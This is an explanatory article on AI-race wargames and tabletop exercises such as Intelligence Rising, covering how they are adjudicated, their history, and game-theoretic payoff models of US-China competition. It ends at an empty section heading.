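# Wargames and Role-Play Exercises of International AI Competition

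## What these exercises are and how they are run

Wargames and role-play exercises of international AI competition are facilitated games in which people play governments and technology companies in a race to build advanced AI. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began running them in 2017. Players since then have included policymakers, AI company staff, academics and students. The organisers' aims have ranged from teaching newcomers about AI risk to preparing governments for sudden change.

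One early game in Cambridge had three players, who acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By the end of the game, the story had reached 2035. Unemployment stood at 17.1%, but most people were content, thanks to social services such as a universal basic income. Several sources had told the New York Times that someone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, though experts dispute the definition. The sources' confidence that the system was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. China was preparing to found a small city on Mars. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) gives this end state as an example. It explains that the players chose only what to attempt, while the facilitator, who runs the game and tells the story, decided how technology advanced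 and what the players' actions caused. Much of what a reader needs to know about any such game is which things the players decided and which the facilitator decided.

### Four names for overlapping things

A *wargame* is an exercise in which people make decisions for opposing sides in an invented conflict and face the consequences. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) acknowledges that no definition is generally agreed. NATO's definition at the time described a simulation of a military operation that follows specific rules, data, methods and procedures. The Ministry thought this left out the players, so it adopted a definition in which their decisions shape events and events shape their decisions. The American military's definition, which appears in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), covers "conflict or competition"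 rather than only war. That sense fits AI best, since the rivals in an AI race may never fight. A computer model that runs without players is not a wargame, and the Ministry distinguishes a wargame from any model used to determine its outcomes.

A *tabletop exercise*, or TTX, is a discussion-based exercise, usually lasting hours, in which players respond to a scenario under a facilitator. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) places it between a decision game and a full-scale wargame. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, the organiser describes a situation and asks questions, and the answers usually don't affect the story. A full-scale wargame lasts days, sometimes more than a week, and can take a year to plan. A TTX is also a wargame if the players oppose one another and their moves have consequences. For example,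 officials on the same side who talk through their response to an imagined accident are taking part in a TTX but not a wargame.

In a *role-play exercise*, players act as particular people or organisations, such as a defence minister or the head of an AI company. The term describes what players do, so role-play can be part of any of the other formats.

A *matrix game* settles events by argument. In the professional version that *How to play matrix games* (2018) outlines, players argue for their actions, a referee judges how likely each is to succeed, and the players roll dice. A successful action becomes part of the story, and the next team starts from there. Domaingue's *Use Matrix Games in Training* allows two to three hours for several rounds. The name misleads people who know some economics, because a matrix game has no payoff matrix, the table that lists each player's possible moves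 and what each combination is worth to each player. Balagan's *Proposed Argument Format for Engle Matrix Games* (Chris Engle devised the format) takes the "matrix" to be the shared picture of the game world, built up from the umpire's briefing, the players' own knowledge and earlier successful arguments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues instead use the word for a grid that scores actions by the resources behind them.

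*AI and Wargaming* (2020) points out that a payoff-matrix game has no state of its own. In a wargame, by contrast, the world the players face in 2029 depends on what they did in 2027.

### One exercise from purpose to report

Work on an exercise should start with its purpose. According to *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* in War on the Rocks, sponsors who ask broad, open questions will probably get a list of topics for later analysis, while those who ask focused questions more often get specific hypotheses. Francis McHugh, who wrote on wargaming for the US Naval War College in 1966, advised designers to make their main aim either to give players experience of making decisions or to give decision-makers information. The Ministry of Defence still quotes him but adds that a game built for one aim usually helps somewhat with the other.

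Purpose also determines whether a game is the right tool. Avin and colleagues draw on earlier writers for five conditions for using one: key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, the options are ambiguous or poorly known, many complex organisations may have to work together, large changes are possible, and the decision-makers are in conflict. A race to AGI meets all five fairly easily.

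The scenario is the background story that leads up to the moment when play begins. AI exercises usually begin a little way into the future, and the scenarios in the early Oxford and Cambridge games started anywhere between 2020 and 2028. Players in those games often picked their own roles, which included governments, militaries, companies, campaign groups and the United Nations. Sometimes the facilitator met each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to develop the role. The organisers asked players to pursue the role's goals within real-world constraints, but not too cautiously. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be one that the player thinks has a 10% chance of happening in reality. A startling move in a game report may therefore be there partly because the organisers asked for unlikely moves.

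Play then proceeds in turns. The early games had four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. Each turn included negotiation, private actions, public actions and an update on the world from the facilitator. Players launched research projects, taxed or broke up technology companies, lured researchers across borders, spied, and interfered with one another's computer systems.

Organisers can also introduce an *inject*, which is new information or an event that no player caused, such as a leaked memo or a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Injects guarantee that players face a particular dilemma in the time available, but they can also crowd out the players' own plans. The course notes in Future of Security's *Wargaming for Security Analysis* advise designers to keep to one or two dilemmas.

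A debrief follows the last turn. In the Oxford and Cambridge games, the facilitator revealed any remaining secrets, and the players judged how well their roles had done against their goals. They also named the developments that surprised them and recorded any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved their actions. Avin and colleagues regard this as a crucial check on the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. The organisers then write an after-action report on what the players did and said, which is often all that outsiders see. A good report distinguishes the players' decisions from those the organisers made for them.

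### Who decides what a move causes

Adjudication means deciding what results from players' moves. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* classifies methods by dimensions that include how much is decided by the referees rather than the game system, and how much chance can affect the outcome.

Under rigid adjudication, a rulebook or a computer program fixes the result. If chance plays no part, the same moves always have the same consequences, so organisers can compare one run (one complete playing by one group) with another, and nobody can accuse the referee of taking sides. The drawback is that the designers' beliefs about the world are built into the rules before play begins. This can help a scholar who has a theory to test. RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016) notes that if the theory is that countries balance against threats, the designer has to decide whose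 perceptions within a country count and what is significant enough to be a threat. But rules work badly for moves that nobody foresaw. They also work only with things that can be counted, and an AI race consists largely of things like politics, morale and influence, which slides from Connections UK, a conference for professional wargamers, class as "unmeasurable".

Dice add chance to a rulebook or a referee's judgement, though a rule or a person still has to set the odds. Suppose a referee gives the Chinese team a one-in-three chance of stealing an American company's best model, and two groups make exactly the same moves up to that point. There is a four-in-nine chance that the theft will succeed in one run and fail in the other, and after that the two stories may have little in common. Dice stop the organisers from steering that event, and players learn that good plans can fail, but any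 single run becomes a poor guide to what usually happens.

In free adjudication, the facilitator decides the results of players' actions. The main reason to choose it is that players can try anything, but the outcome then depends on what the facilitator believes. Avin and colleagues report that results in their early games relied heavily on the facilitator's "world model", though a random number generator sometimes helped. Rules reduce this problem but don't remove it. In Intelligence Rising, the structured game that grew out of those role-plays, facilitators still differed in how they resolved the nationalisation of a company and in how safe they decided an advanced AI system was. The safety decision may be the most important in the game, because a facilitator who thinks safe AI is very hard to build will tend to narrate a catastrophe where a more hopeful colleague, given the same moves,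 would not.

A *white cell* is one or more people whose only role is to adjudicate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues see a use for it when players might doubt the facilitator's objectivity, whether or not they say so. Several judges can bring expertise that one facilitator lacks and can correct one another, but if they share an assumption, it will carry more authority in the game than it would coming from one person. A white cell also takes staff and time. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe Global 21, the largest wargame in the history of the US Naval War College, which had over 700 participants and ran for nine 20-hour days. Adjudication of the fighting combined expert judgment with simulation models, which needed so much tactical detail that adjudicators and a few trusted players had to supply it on the commanders' behalf. Analysts in the adjudication cell helped work out who had actually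 made each decision, which a TTX with a single facilitator has nobody to spare for.

### Bartels's four purposes, and teaching

Elizabeth Bartels, co-director of the Center for Gaming at RAND, an American policy research organisation, divided policy games into four archetypes in 2020. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise these archetypes; the AI examples here are only illustrations. A *system exploration* game draws out experts' mental models of a problem and how it may develop. The organisers might put chip engineers, diplomats and AI researchers into one scenario and note where their expectations differ. In an *alternative conditions* game, organisers compare players' decisions under different circumstances, for instance by running the same crisis with and without a treaty in force. In an *innovation* game, they look for options that break with the status quo. In an *evaluation* game,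 they judge players' actions against a standard, such as whether a government warned its allies within a day.

These purposes require different designs. To compare conditions, organisers need consistent adjudication and several runs that differ in only one respect, so that they can tell the effect of a treaty, for example, from the effect of a different umpire. A game meant to produce new options needs loose rules, because players cannot invent much if they choose from a fixed list.

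All four kinds collect information for people outside the exercise, whereas a teaching game succeeds if the players leave understanding more, even if nobody writes anything down. Bartels, who has written separately about teaching games, puts ten- or fifteen-minute mini-games at the simple end. One example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The instructor designs everything in a mini-game, so students learn what the instructor meant to teach. In a larger role-play, students bring in their own experience and teach one another. The instructor cannot check every exchange, and Bartels warns of a very real chance that play will reinforce incorrect lessons.

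Intelligence Rising was designed mainly for teaching, but its creators also use it to explore possible futures. In the handbook of CICDE, the French armed forces' doctrine centre, games that test a concept have rigid rules and the most realistic data possible. By that standard, an open-ended AI role-play is a poor test, though it may still teach or suggest ideas. Scholars disagree about whether games of any kind count as evidence.

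### Built-in results and results that players produce

A *built-in result* follows from the rules or the scenario, so no move open to the players could have changed it. Suppose the organisers write a scenario in which a Chinese laboratory catches up with the leading American one in 2028, whatever the players do. If ten groups play it and all ten find themselves in a close race, that finding is worthless because the organisers wrote it into the scenario. If eight of the ten American teams respond by cutting their safety testing, the players produced that result, and it at least shows what those people did under that pressure.

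In real games, the effects of the design and the players' choices are usually harder to separate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had the rapid progress of private companies in mind when they designed Intelligence Rising, so companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments act early on regulation or foresight. Companies outpaced governments in most games, but because the design favored that outcome, it cannot confirm that the same will happen in reality. The rules did give government players a chance to prevent it, and most acted too late or too timidly. That failure reflects the players' choices, though it also depended on the facilitator's judgment of how well their policies worked.

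### From Prussian officers to AGI

Modern wargaming began in Prussia. Avin and colleagues date it to the late eighteenth century, while the Ministry of Defence dates the modern form to the 1820s, when two officers, von Reisswitz and his son, wrote instructions for a *Kriegsspiel* ("wargame"). The firmest date is 1824, when General von Müffling, the chief of the Prussian General Staff, saw a demonstration and introduced the game to the army. German practice later split into a rigid Kriegsspiel, which followed an extensive rulebook, and a free one, in which an umpire had wide discretion. The Naval Postgraduate School in the United States likens the free form to today's seminar games, and most AI exercises take this form.

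After the Second World War, some games shifted their focus from battlefield command to decisions by political leaders. RAND has made tabletop wargames for Pentagon policymakers since the 1950s, according to The Washington Times (2020), and the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield ran political games at MIT from the end of that decade. The US government's Sigma series started in 1962 under President Kennedy and continued until 1967. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies wargaming at the Hoover Institution, notes that two of the 1964 games had especially influential players, and that a preface to the reports explained that this was not a typical wargame. The organisers called these political-military games because diplomacy, intelligence and economics mattered in them as much as armed force. Exercises in which two rival presidents and a company chief bargain over AI draw more on Sigma than on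 Kriegsspiel.

The AI role-plays began in July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin, at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, tried out an exercise with no fixed structure. Gruetzemacher and colleagues elsewhere date the initial development of Intelligence Rising to 2018, which fits if the 2017 sessions were its forerunner. By the time of the 2020 paper, the team had held over 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants. A five-day workshop in Oxford in the late summer of 2019 produced the first complete structured version, and facilitators went on to run 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

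Gruetzemacher and colleagues published their account of those 43 games in 2025 and called it the first study to report results from gaming AI futures. By 2026, RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI claimed "hundreds" of simulations in its "Day After" AGI series alone, intended for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. RAND gives no yearly count and does not define what counts as one simulation, so the two totals are not strictly comparable.

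## Payoff-matrix models of the AI race and what they hold fixed

Game theorists study the same rivalry without human players, by writing down a payoff matrix and calculating what a side that cares only about its own payoffs would do. People who say that neither the United States nor China can risk slowing down usually rely on such a calculation, whether or not they write it out.

### One matrix, three games

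Suppose each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race towards AGI or hold back. Each values racing alone at 4, joint restraint at 3, a joint race at 2 and restraint alone at 1. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

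If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is a dominant strategy because it earns one more point either way. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because a country that fully believes its rival will hold back still does better by racing. A treaty that took more than one point from any country that raced would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

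Suppose the value of racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because a lone racer might lose control of its own system. The United States now prefers to hold back if China does, since 3 is more than 2.5, but it still prefers to race if China races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Joint restraint and a joint race are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own move. Which one results depends on what each side expects the other to do. With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it puts the chance of Chinese restraint above two in three, so inspections that raised its confidence that far might be enough to persuade it to hold back, without any penalty for racing.

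The game becomes chicken if the payoff for racing alone returns to 4 and the payoff for a joint race falls from 2 to 0, perhaps because two hurried projects would make a disaster very likely. The United States should then race if China holds back and hold back if China races, because 1 beats 0. Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In the stable outcomes, one country races and the other gives way, so each wants to convince its rival that it will never stop. Reassurance worked in the stag hunt but backfires here, because China will race if it is certain that the United States will hold back.

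The recommended policy therefore shifts from penalties to inspections to a show of resolve as one number changes, and nobody has measured any of these numbers. The value of racing alone is especially doubtful. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence.

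### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, responds to writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable. In the post's model, a country that builds alone either wins the race or loses control of its AI, which is a disaster for everyone. If nobody builds, nothing changes. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of losing control is low and a stag hunt when it is high, and the crossover depends on how bad the disaster is compared with how good winning is. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover comes at a 10% risk, because a 90% chance of gaining 1 then exactly offsets a 10% chance of losing 9. If the disaster is 99 times as bad, the crossover comes at 1%.

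One reader objected that leaders may weigh the payoffs differently. Building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age, which would make winning worth far more to that leader and raise the crossover.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, the outcome depends on how evenly matched the states are. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins (a figure based on expert surveys), or pauses for maximum safety. A state that pauses can still win in this model, which is odd for a moratorium. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, the paper's formulas imply that both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is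 a stag hunt, and above that each state pauses even if its rival races. If the loser of a safe race still gets 30% of the winner's benefit, the cut-offs fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When the states are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up.

The paper cites polls, open letters and the founding of AI safety institutes to argue that governments and the public increasingly fear losing control. These are reasonable evidence of the direction of opinion, but they don't show whether a particular government is at 1 or at 6.

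### RAND's two models

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built RAND's matrix from its component probabilities and payoffs. Two identical countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and receive a payoff *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*, which covers misuse of the technology, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

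The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the extra chance of being first that a country gains by accelerating alone, multiplied by the advantage of being first. Let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be a quarter. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance from a half to three quarters, a gain of 0.25 × 8, or 2. If *c* is 1, both countries accelerate. If *c* is 3, the game is a stag hunt, which the paper calls by the broader name of a coordination game. The paper summarises the result as a comparison of the benefits of being first with the risks of accelerating, but joint restraint is easier to sustain than that summary suggests. In this example the first mover's advantage is 8, and a shared cost of just over 2 is enough to make joint restraint stable.

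A joint race is stable too, however large *c* is. A country whose rival has accelerated bears *c* anyway, so it may as well accelerate. This follows from the assumption that a second racer adds no danger, which the LessWrong model shares. The assumption also helps Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken as unrealistic, since chicken would require something like a negative cost of acceleration in the RAND model. But if the cost is 1 when one country accelerates and 4 when both do, with everything else unchanged, racing alone is worth 7, joint restraint 6, restraint alone 3 and a joint race 2, which is chicken. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed cost among their limitations and acknowledge that changing it would change the game.

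In this model, the countries also choose again in each round until AGI arrives, collecting ordinary returns from better AI in the meantime. The further off AGI is, the more those returns matter. In the example with *c* at 1, if AGI has an even chance of arriving in any round, joint restraint is stable only if it earns at least 1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is one in ten, about 0.11 is enough. The returns are free variables, though a company selling access to its newest model might expect acceleration to earn more. Even if acceleration does earn more, the threat of racing forever after a betrayal can keep both countries restrained, provided that AGI is distant enough and joint restraint earns more than a joint race in the meantime.

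They conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until the two countries share an understanding of the risks and can verify each other's restraint. They acknowledge that the payoff matrix leaves out several possibilities. Coming second might be better than coming first, and a minor accident might cause a public backlash that slows the country that hurried. The two countries may also want different things, with the United States perhaps more focused on building the most advanced models and China on spreading their use.

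*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation between the United States and China would produce the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come with an AGI breakthrough, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when Root adds accumulating dangers such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation. RAND's summary lists no specific limitations of these findings, though it claims only that the models formalise "some of the strategic dynamics".

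Both papers find that shared danger can make cooperation possible. Repeating the game can sustain restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model but makes matters worse in Root's. This is most likely because countries in Root's model can sabotage each other, and a country that expects sabotage next year has less reason to be patient now.

### Five things a simple matrix fixes in advance

1. The players. There are usually two, both states. Abraham and colleagues assume that companies follow the pace their government sets. Roussel and colleagues defend the choice of two by pointing to how few countries have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent, and they expect that adding players would leave less room for a stable pause.

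2. The moves. A country can race or hold back, and nothing else. Yet Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system) or of algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in Intelligence Rising, and other exercises have produced moves that nobody had listed. RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends resilience alongside mutual restraint and assurance, and resilience has no row in the table either.

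3. Each state as a single mind. "The United States" has one ranking of outcomes and acts on it. Roussel and colleagues point out that a party facing a presidential election every four years may choose policies that contradict the country's long-term interest. A matrix also leaves out friction inside governments, which is easier to see when several officials have to share the American decision, as in RAND's simulated White House meetings.

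4. The payoffs. The modeller chooses them, and the choice can settle the answer. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety enters only as something that slows capability down, so the states race however dangerous racing is.

5. What each side knows. In RAND's 2025 model, both countries have the same information and judge the risks and benefits identically. Neither can be ahead in secret, or wrongly believe that it is behind.

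### The theorists' reply

Game theorists can answer that a larger model can include whatever a small matrix leaves out, and they are clearly right about hidden information. In September 2026, after Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, the only equilibrium is a race, but when it is high, only what they call pacing survives, in which the leader stops and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh then hide each firm's progress for a fixed time. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain.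 They wrote about firms but think the results might apply to the United States and China.

More openness is not always safer, though. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* compares races in which states have no information, private information or public information about capabilities. Learning each other's capabilities can calm states that turn out to be far apart, but it can also intensify competition between states that turn out to be close. Other models drop the assumption that rivals are equal. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind may wait to use a risky technology until it has caught up, provided the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable.

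The reply is weaker on domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues mention elections only as a possible extension, and Abraham and colleagues leave firms and differing perceptions for future work. A model could include a president, a legislature and three companies, but each addition needs its own payoffs, and Roussel and colleagues warn that complexity can make a model opaque and less widely applicable. Richer models also don't always predict a single outcome. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing and pacing are both equilibria when the danger is in a middle range, and the payoffs don't determine which the firms will choose.

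So game theory can express what exercises capture, but watching people play can show a modeller what to include. Sometimes even a tightly controlled game does this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race with fixed payoffs, and unsafe development attracted them when it offered a chance to recover from a disadvantage. High risk to themselves made them more careful, but their general attitude to risk did little to explain their choices. Nobody is behind in a one-shot matrix with identical players, so a modeller who started from one would have to think of including being behind as a variable without prompting.

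Theft in Intelligence Rising shows how such a discovery can change a model. In the matrix at the start of this section, racing alone is worth 4 because the racer keeps its lead. If the rival can steal the finished system, racing alone may be worth only 2.5, and as long as the country that held back still ends up with less than 2, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Players can suggest adding theft to the model, but they cannot determine how much it lowers the payoff, which depends on how well companies protect their systems and how quickly a thief could use a stolen one.

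## The rules of Intelligence Rising

Players of Intelligence Rising can attempt almost anything, including theft. The rules limit how much each team can attempt at once, score the team's strengths, set the order in which technologies arrive and define victory. The designers added these rules in stages during 2019 and 2020, partly to fix problems from earlier games.

### From free-form play to a structured game

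According to *Intelligence Rising*, a web page by CSER, the Cambridge centre where Shahar Avin worked, he got the idea for the game in 2017 when he visited Oxford and joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI that "did not end well". *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) says the game came directly from his study of methods for thinking about AI futures, which identified scenario role-plays as an important tool. Both accounts may be true.

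The free-form games of the first two years usually went on until someone built radically transformative AI (RTAI), the game's term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The scenarios had so little in common that Avin and colleagues found it difficult to identify patterns across them. They later noticed that players also varied in how well they knew their roles. Many had some idea of what an American president cares about, but fewer knew what the head of an AI lab can do.

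The version that came out of the 2019 workshop had a fixed cast of eight: the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI at Alphabet and Tencent. Each player received one sheet describing their character and another describing the character's organisation. The designers left out campaign groups and smaller countries because, in the free-form games, teams that could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern it had few options and rarely affected the outcome. They also added a map of future technologies, dice for research and a counter called "world chaos", which rose as AI caused harm. CSER says these changes made games more consistent, let a wider range of people take part and reduced the expertise facilitators needed.

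The map caused a new problem. As more AI capabilities became available, some players chose at random, some took the first option that seemed good enough, and others aimed for one distant technology. Avin and colleagues thought this was partly an effect of the game's design but might also reflect a real difficulty.

After a second workshop in February 2020, the pandemic led the team to build an online version, which they began testing that April on Google Slides and the chat service Discord. They reduced the map to two lanes, wrote formal conditions for winning and losing, and added "concerns", which are harmful side effects of AI products that players can try to reduce. CSER says the aim was to keep the game focused on its main purposes and make it easier to evaluate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that these core rules did not change significantly in the 43 games they studied.

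### Teams, powers and technologies

The standard game has four teams, which represent the governments of the United States and China and one technology company from each country. The companies are usually Alphabet and Tencent, though Microsoft and Baidu have also appeared. The designers chose Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. By 2025, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, players could represent OpenAI or DeepSeek, and larger groups could add another company.

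Each team has four scores. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the briefing slides for players, explains their uses:

- Soft power shapes public opinion, attracts researchers and helps to pass laws.
- Hard power is military force.
- Cyber power lets a team break into other teams' systems or defend its own.
- Budget pays for researchers and for raising the other three scores.

A fifth number, AI talent, measures how much research a team can do. It stands for researchers, data and computing hardware together.

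Players put talent into the *technology tree*, a chart showing which AI advances depend on which others. The tree has two lanes with four levels each. One lane covers language and models of the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. A basic technology unlocks products and capabilities, and each card shows its reward. In one set of sample cards, a general language model gives its developer one extra point of talent. It also unlocks a product that continues a user's text (one point of budget) and a capability for automated propaganda (one point of soft power).

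Talent produces more talent, so a team that succeeds early is more likely to succeed again. The rules therefore create some of the pressure to keep up, even if every player dislikes racing.

Basic research at the fourth level leads to two kinds of RTAI. One is AGI, which in this game means a single system that pursues goals autonomously. The other is comprehensive AI services (CAIS), the researcher Eric Drexler's idea of many specialised systems that together could do what a general one could. The tree also contains safety technologies, which give a team little benefit until someone is about to deploy RTAI.

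The designers deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than they expected in reality, although they later found the pace surprisingly accurate. They wanted players to consider that AI might advance faster than the players thought. A fast game also ends before world politics has become unrecognisable. Avin and colleagues told players about this bias in every debrief.

### What happens in a turn

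A turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. The slides allow for four to six turns, while CSER describes games that span ten to fourteen years, or five to seven turns. Teams start by negotiating, openly or in private, and don't have to tell the truth.

Each team then chooses two policy actions, which can be anything its organisation could plausibly try. A government might offer visas to AI researchers or blockade a port, and a company might lobby Congress or spy on a competitor. Because of the limit, a White House that uses both actions on Taiwan cannot regulate AI in the same two years. Each team must also assign all of its talent to research or product development.

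Teams can keep some of these choices secret, but according to the slides they must take at least one public policy action per turn. Each team commits before seeing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together, tells each team privately about its secret ones and describes the new state of the world.

The facilitator settles uncertain moves with six-sided dice, and a five or a six counts as a success. In research, a team rolls one die for each point of talent on a project. If one success is enough, a project with one point has a 33% chance, one with three points has 70%, and one with five has 87%. Each extra die adds less than the one before, so a team with six points does better on average with two projects of three points each than with one project of six. For the same reason, a team loses little by moving a couple of points into a secret project.

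### How a team wins and how everyone loses

According to the slides, a team wins if one of its powers, including its budget, stays three points above the next highest (presumably the next team's score in the same power) for a full turn, or if it develops AGI or CAIS safely. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if somebody develops RTAI without sufficient safety measures. Global stability, which replaced world chaos, starts at seven out of ten and falls when AI causes problems that nobody addresses or when rivals attack one another.

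When a team is about to deploy RTAI, the facilitator usually offers it an explicit chance to delay. If the team goes ahead, a roll decides whether the system is safe, and the facilitator judges how much the safety research so far should improve the odds. Teams that deploy on the same turn roll separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. Given equal care, it is therefore more dangerous for several teams to deploy at once than for one to deploy alone. If each team's system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 64% with two teams and about 51% with three.

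The facilitator typically rolls even when a treaty holds until everyone is highly confident in a system's safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want the roll to represent how hard it is both to govern the technology and to make it safe.

Intelligence Rising has no victory condition for cooperation. In the payoff matrices of the previous section, two countries that held back were each rewarded for it. In this game, a team that negotiates a pause may prevent the shared loss, but it still wins only by pulling ahead or by building RTAI safely. Players who care about their role's goals can ignore this, but when players break agreements, the first thing to check is what those agreements earned them.

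### Elections, nationalisation and treaties

The American team faces an election every two turns, or every four years of game time. A die roll decides the result, but the facilitator takes into account factors such as the economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign interference. If the presidency changes hands, the same players have to portray the new president and may abandon the policies they just negotiated. Only the United States has elections in the game, so the rules create some of the difference between an erratic America and a steadier China.

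The Chinese government can also nationalise a Chinese company fairly easily, while an American attempt has to pass extra checks. These include a test of internal stability, which represents opposition in Congress, and an opposed soft power roll between the government and the company, which represents a legal challenge. The designers' view of the two political systems is reasonable, but because the rules assume it, the game's results are not evidence that nationalisation is easier in China.

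Under an optional rule, after the parties sign a treaty, the facilitator secretly asks each one whether it will comply or try to defect, and tells it how easy cheating would be. The more effort the parties put into verification, the harder cheating is. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, except that the players negotiated the treaty themselves and no payoff table sets the value of breaking it.

### An invented turn

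The following example turn is made up, including its scores and dice results. For simplicity, it assumes that a team rolls one die for each point of power it commits to an action and keeps those points afterwards.

The game began in 2029 and is in its second turn, which covers 2031 and 2032. Global stability is at six. China has a cyber power of six, the United States and Alphabet have four each, and Tencent has three. During negotiations, the American team asks Alphabet not to develop more advanced AI until safety research catches up, and Alphabet agrees. It is only a verbal promise, so the facilitator doesn't use the treaty check. The teams then commit their moves, of which four matter here:

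- Alphabet openly assigns two points of talent to safety research, and secretly assigns three to the next technology in the reinforcement learning lane.
- China secretly commits all six points of cyber power to stealing Alphabet's research.
- The United States commits five points of soft power to a law requiring safety tests before a company releases a new AI system.
- Tencent assigns three points of talent to software that automates office work.

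Alphabet rolls 6, 3 and 1 for its secret project, which succeeds, and 4 and 2 for safety, which fails. For the theft, China rolls 6, 5, 3, 2, 2 and 1 for two successes, while Alphabet defends with 5, 4, 3 and 1 for one success. China had a 54% chance of rolling more successes than Alphabet.

The dice rolls don't determine what China stole, because all the moves were simultaneous and the hackers might have entered Alphabet's systems before or after the breakthrough. The facilitator decides that they entered afterwards, without Alphabet noticing. China now has the new technology and knows that Alphabet broke its promise.

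Because the industry opposes the American law, the facilitator requires two successes, which five dice produce 54% of the time. The roll is 6, 4, 3, 2 and 2, so the bill stalls in Congress. Tencent rolls 5, 5 and 1 and releases its product. The product brings a concern about unemployment, and since no team spends an action on it, global stability falls to five. For the election, the facilitator judges that rising unemployment has cut the ruling party's chance of winning from one in two to one in three, and rolls a 3, so the American players will start the next turn as a president from the other party.

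| Event | Players' part | Rules' part | Facilitator's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's breakthrough | Breaking the promise and assigning the talent | One die per point; five or six succeeds | Little beyond the story |
| China's theft | Choosing the target and committing every point | An opposed roll | The theft came after the breakthrough and went unnoticed |
| The failed safety law | Proposing it | Soft power supplied the dice | One success was not enough |
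| The fall in stability | Tencent's release, which nobody responded to | Neglected concerns lower stability | Little beyond the story |
| The change of president | Leaving unemployment alone | An election every second turn | Lower odds for the ruling party |

If the facilitator had put the break-in before the breakthrough, China would have gained nothing new and Alphabet's secret would have been safe. The order of these events could decide the game. If the stolen technology let China develop a capability worth one point of cyber power on the next turn, its score would rise to seven, three above the next highest, and the other teams would have one full turn to close the gap. An after-action report saying only that China stole Alphabet's work and won would credit Chinese strategy with a win that depended partly on the facilitator's ruling about which event came first.

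### The policy tree, the charity and newer versions

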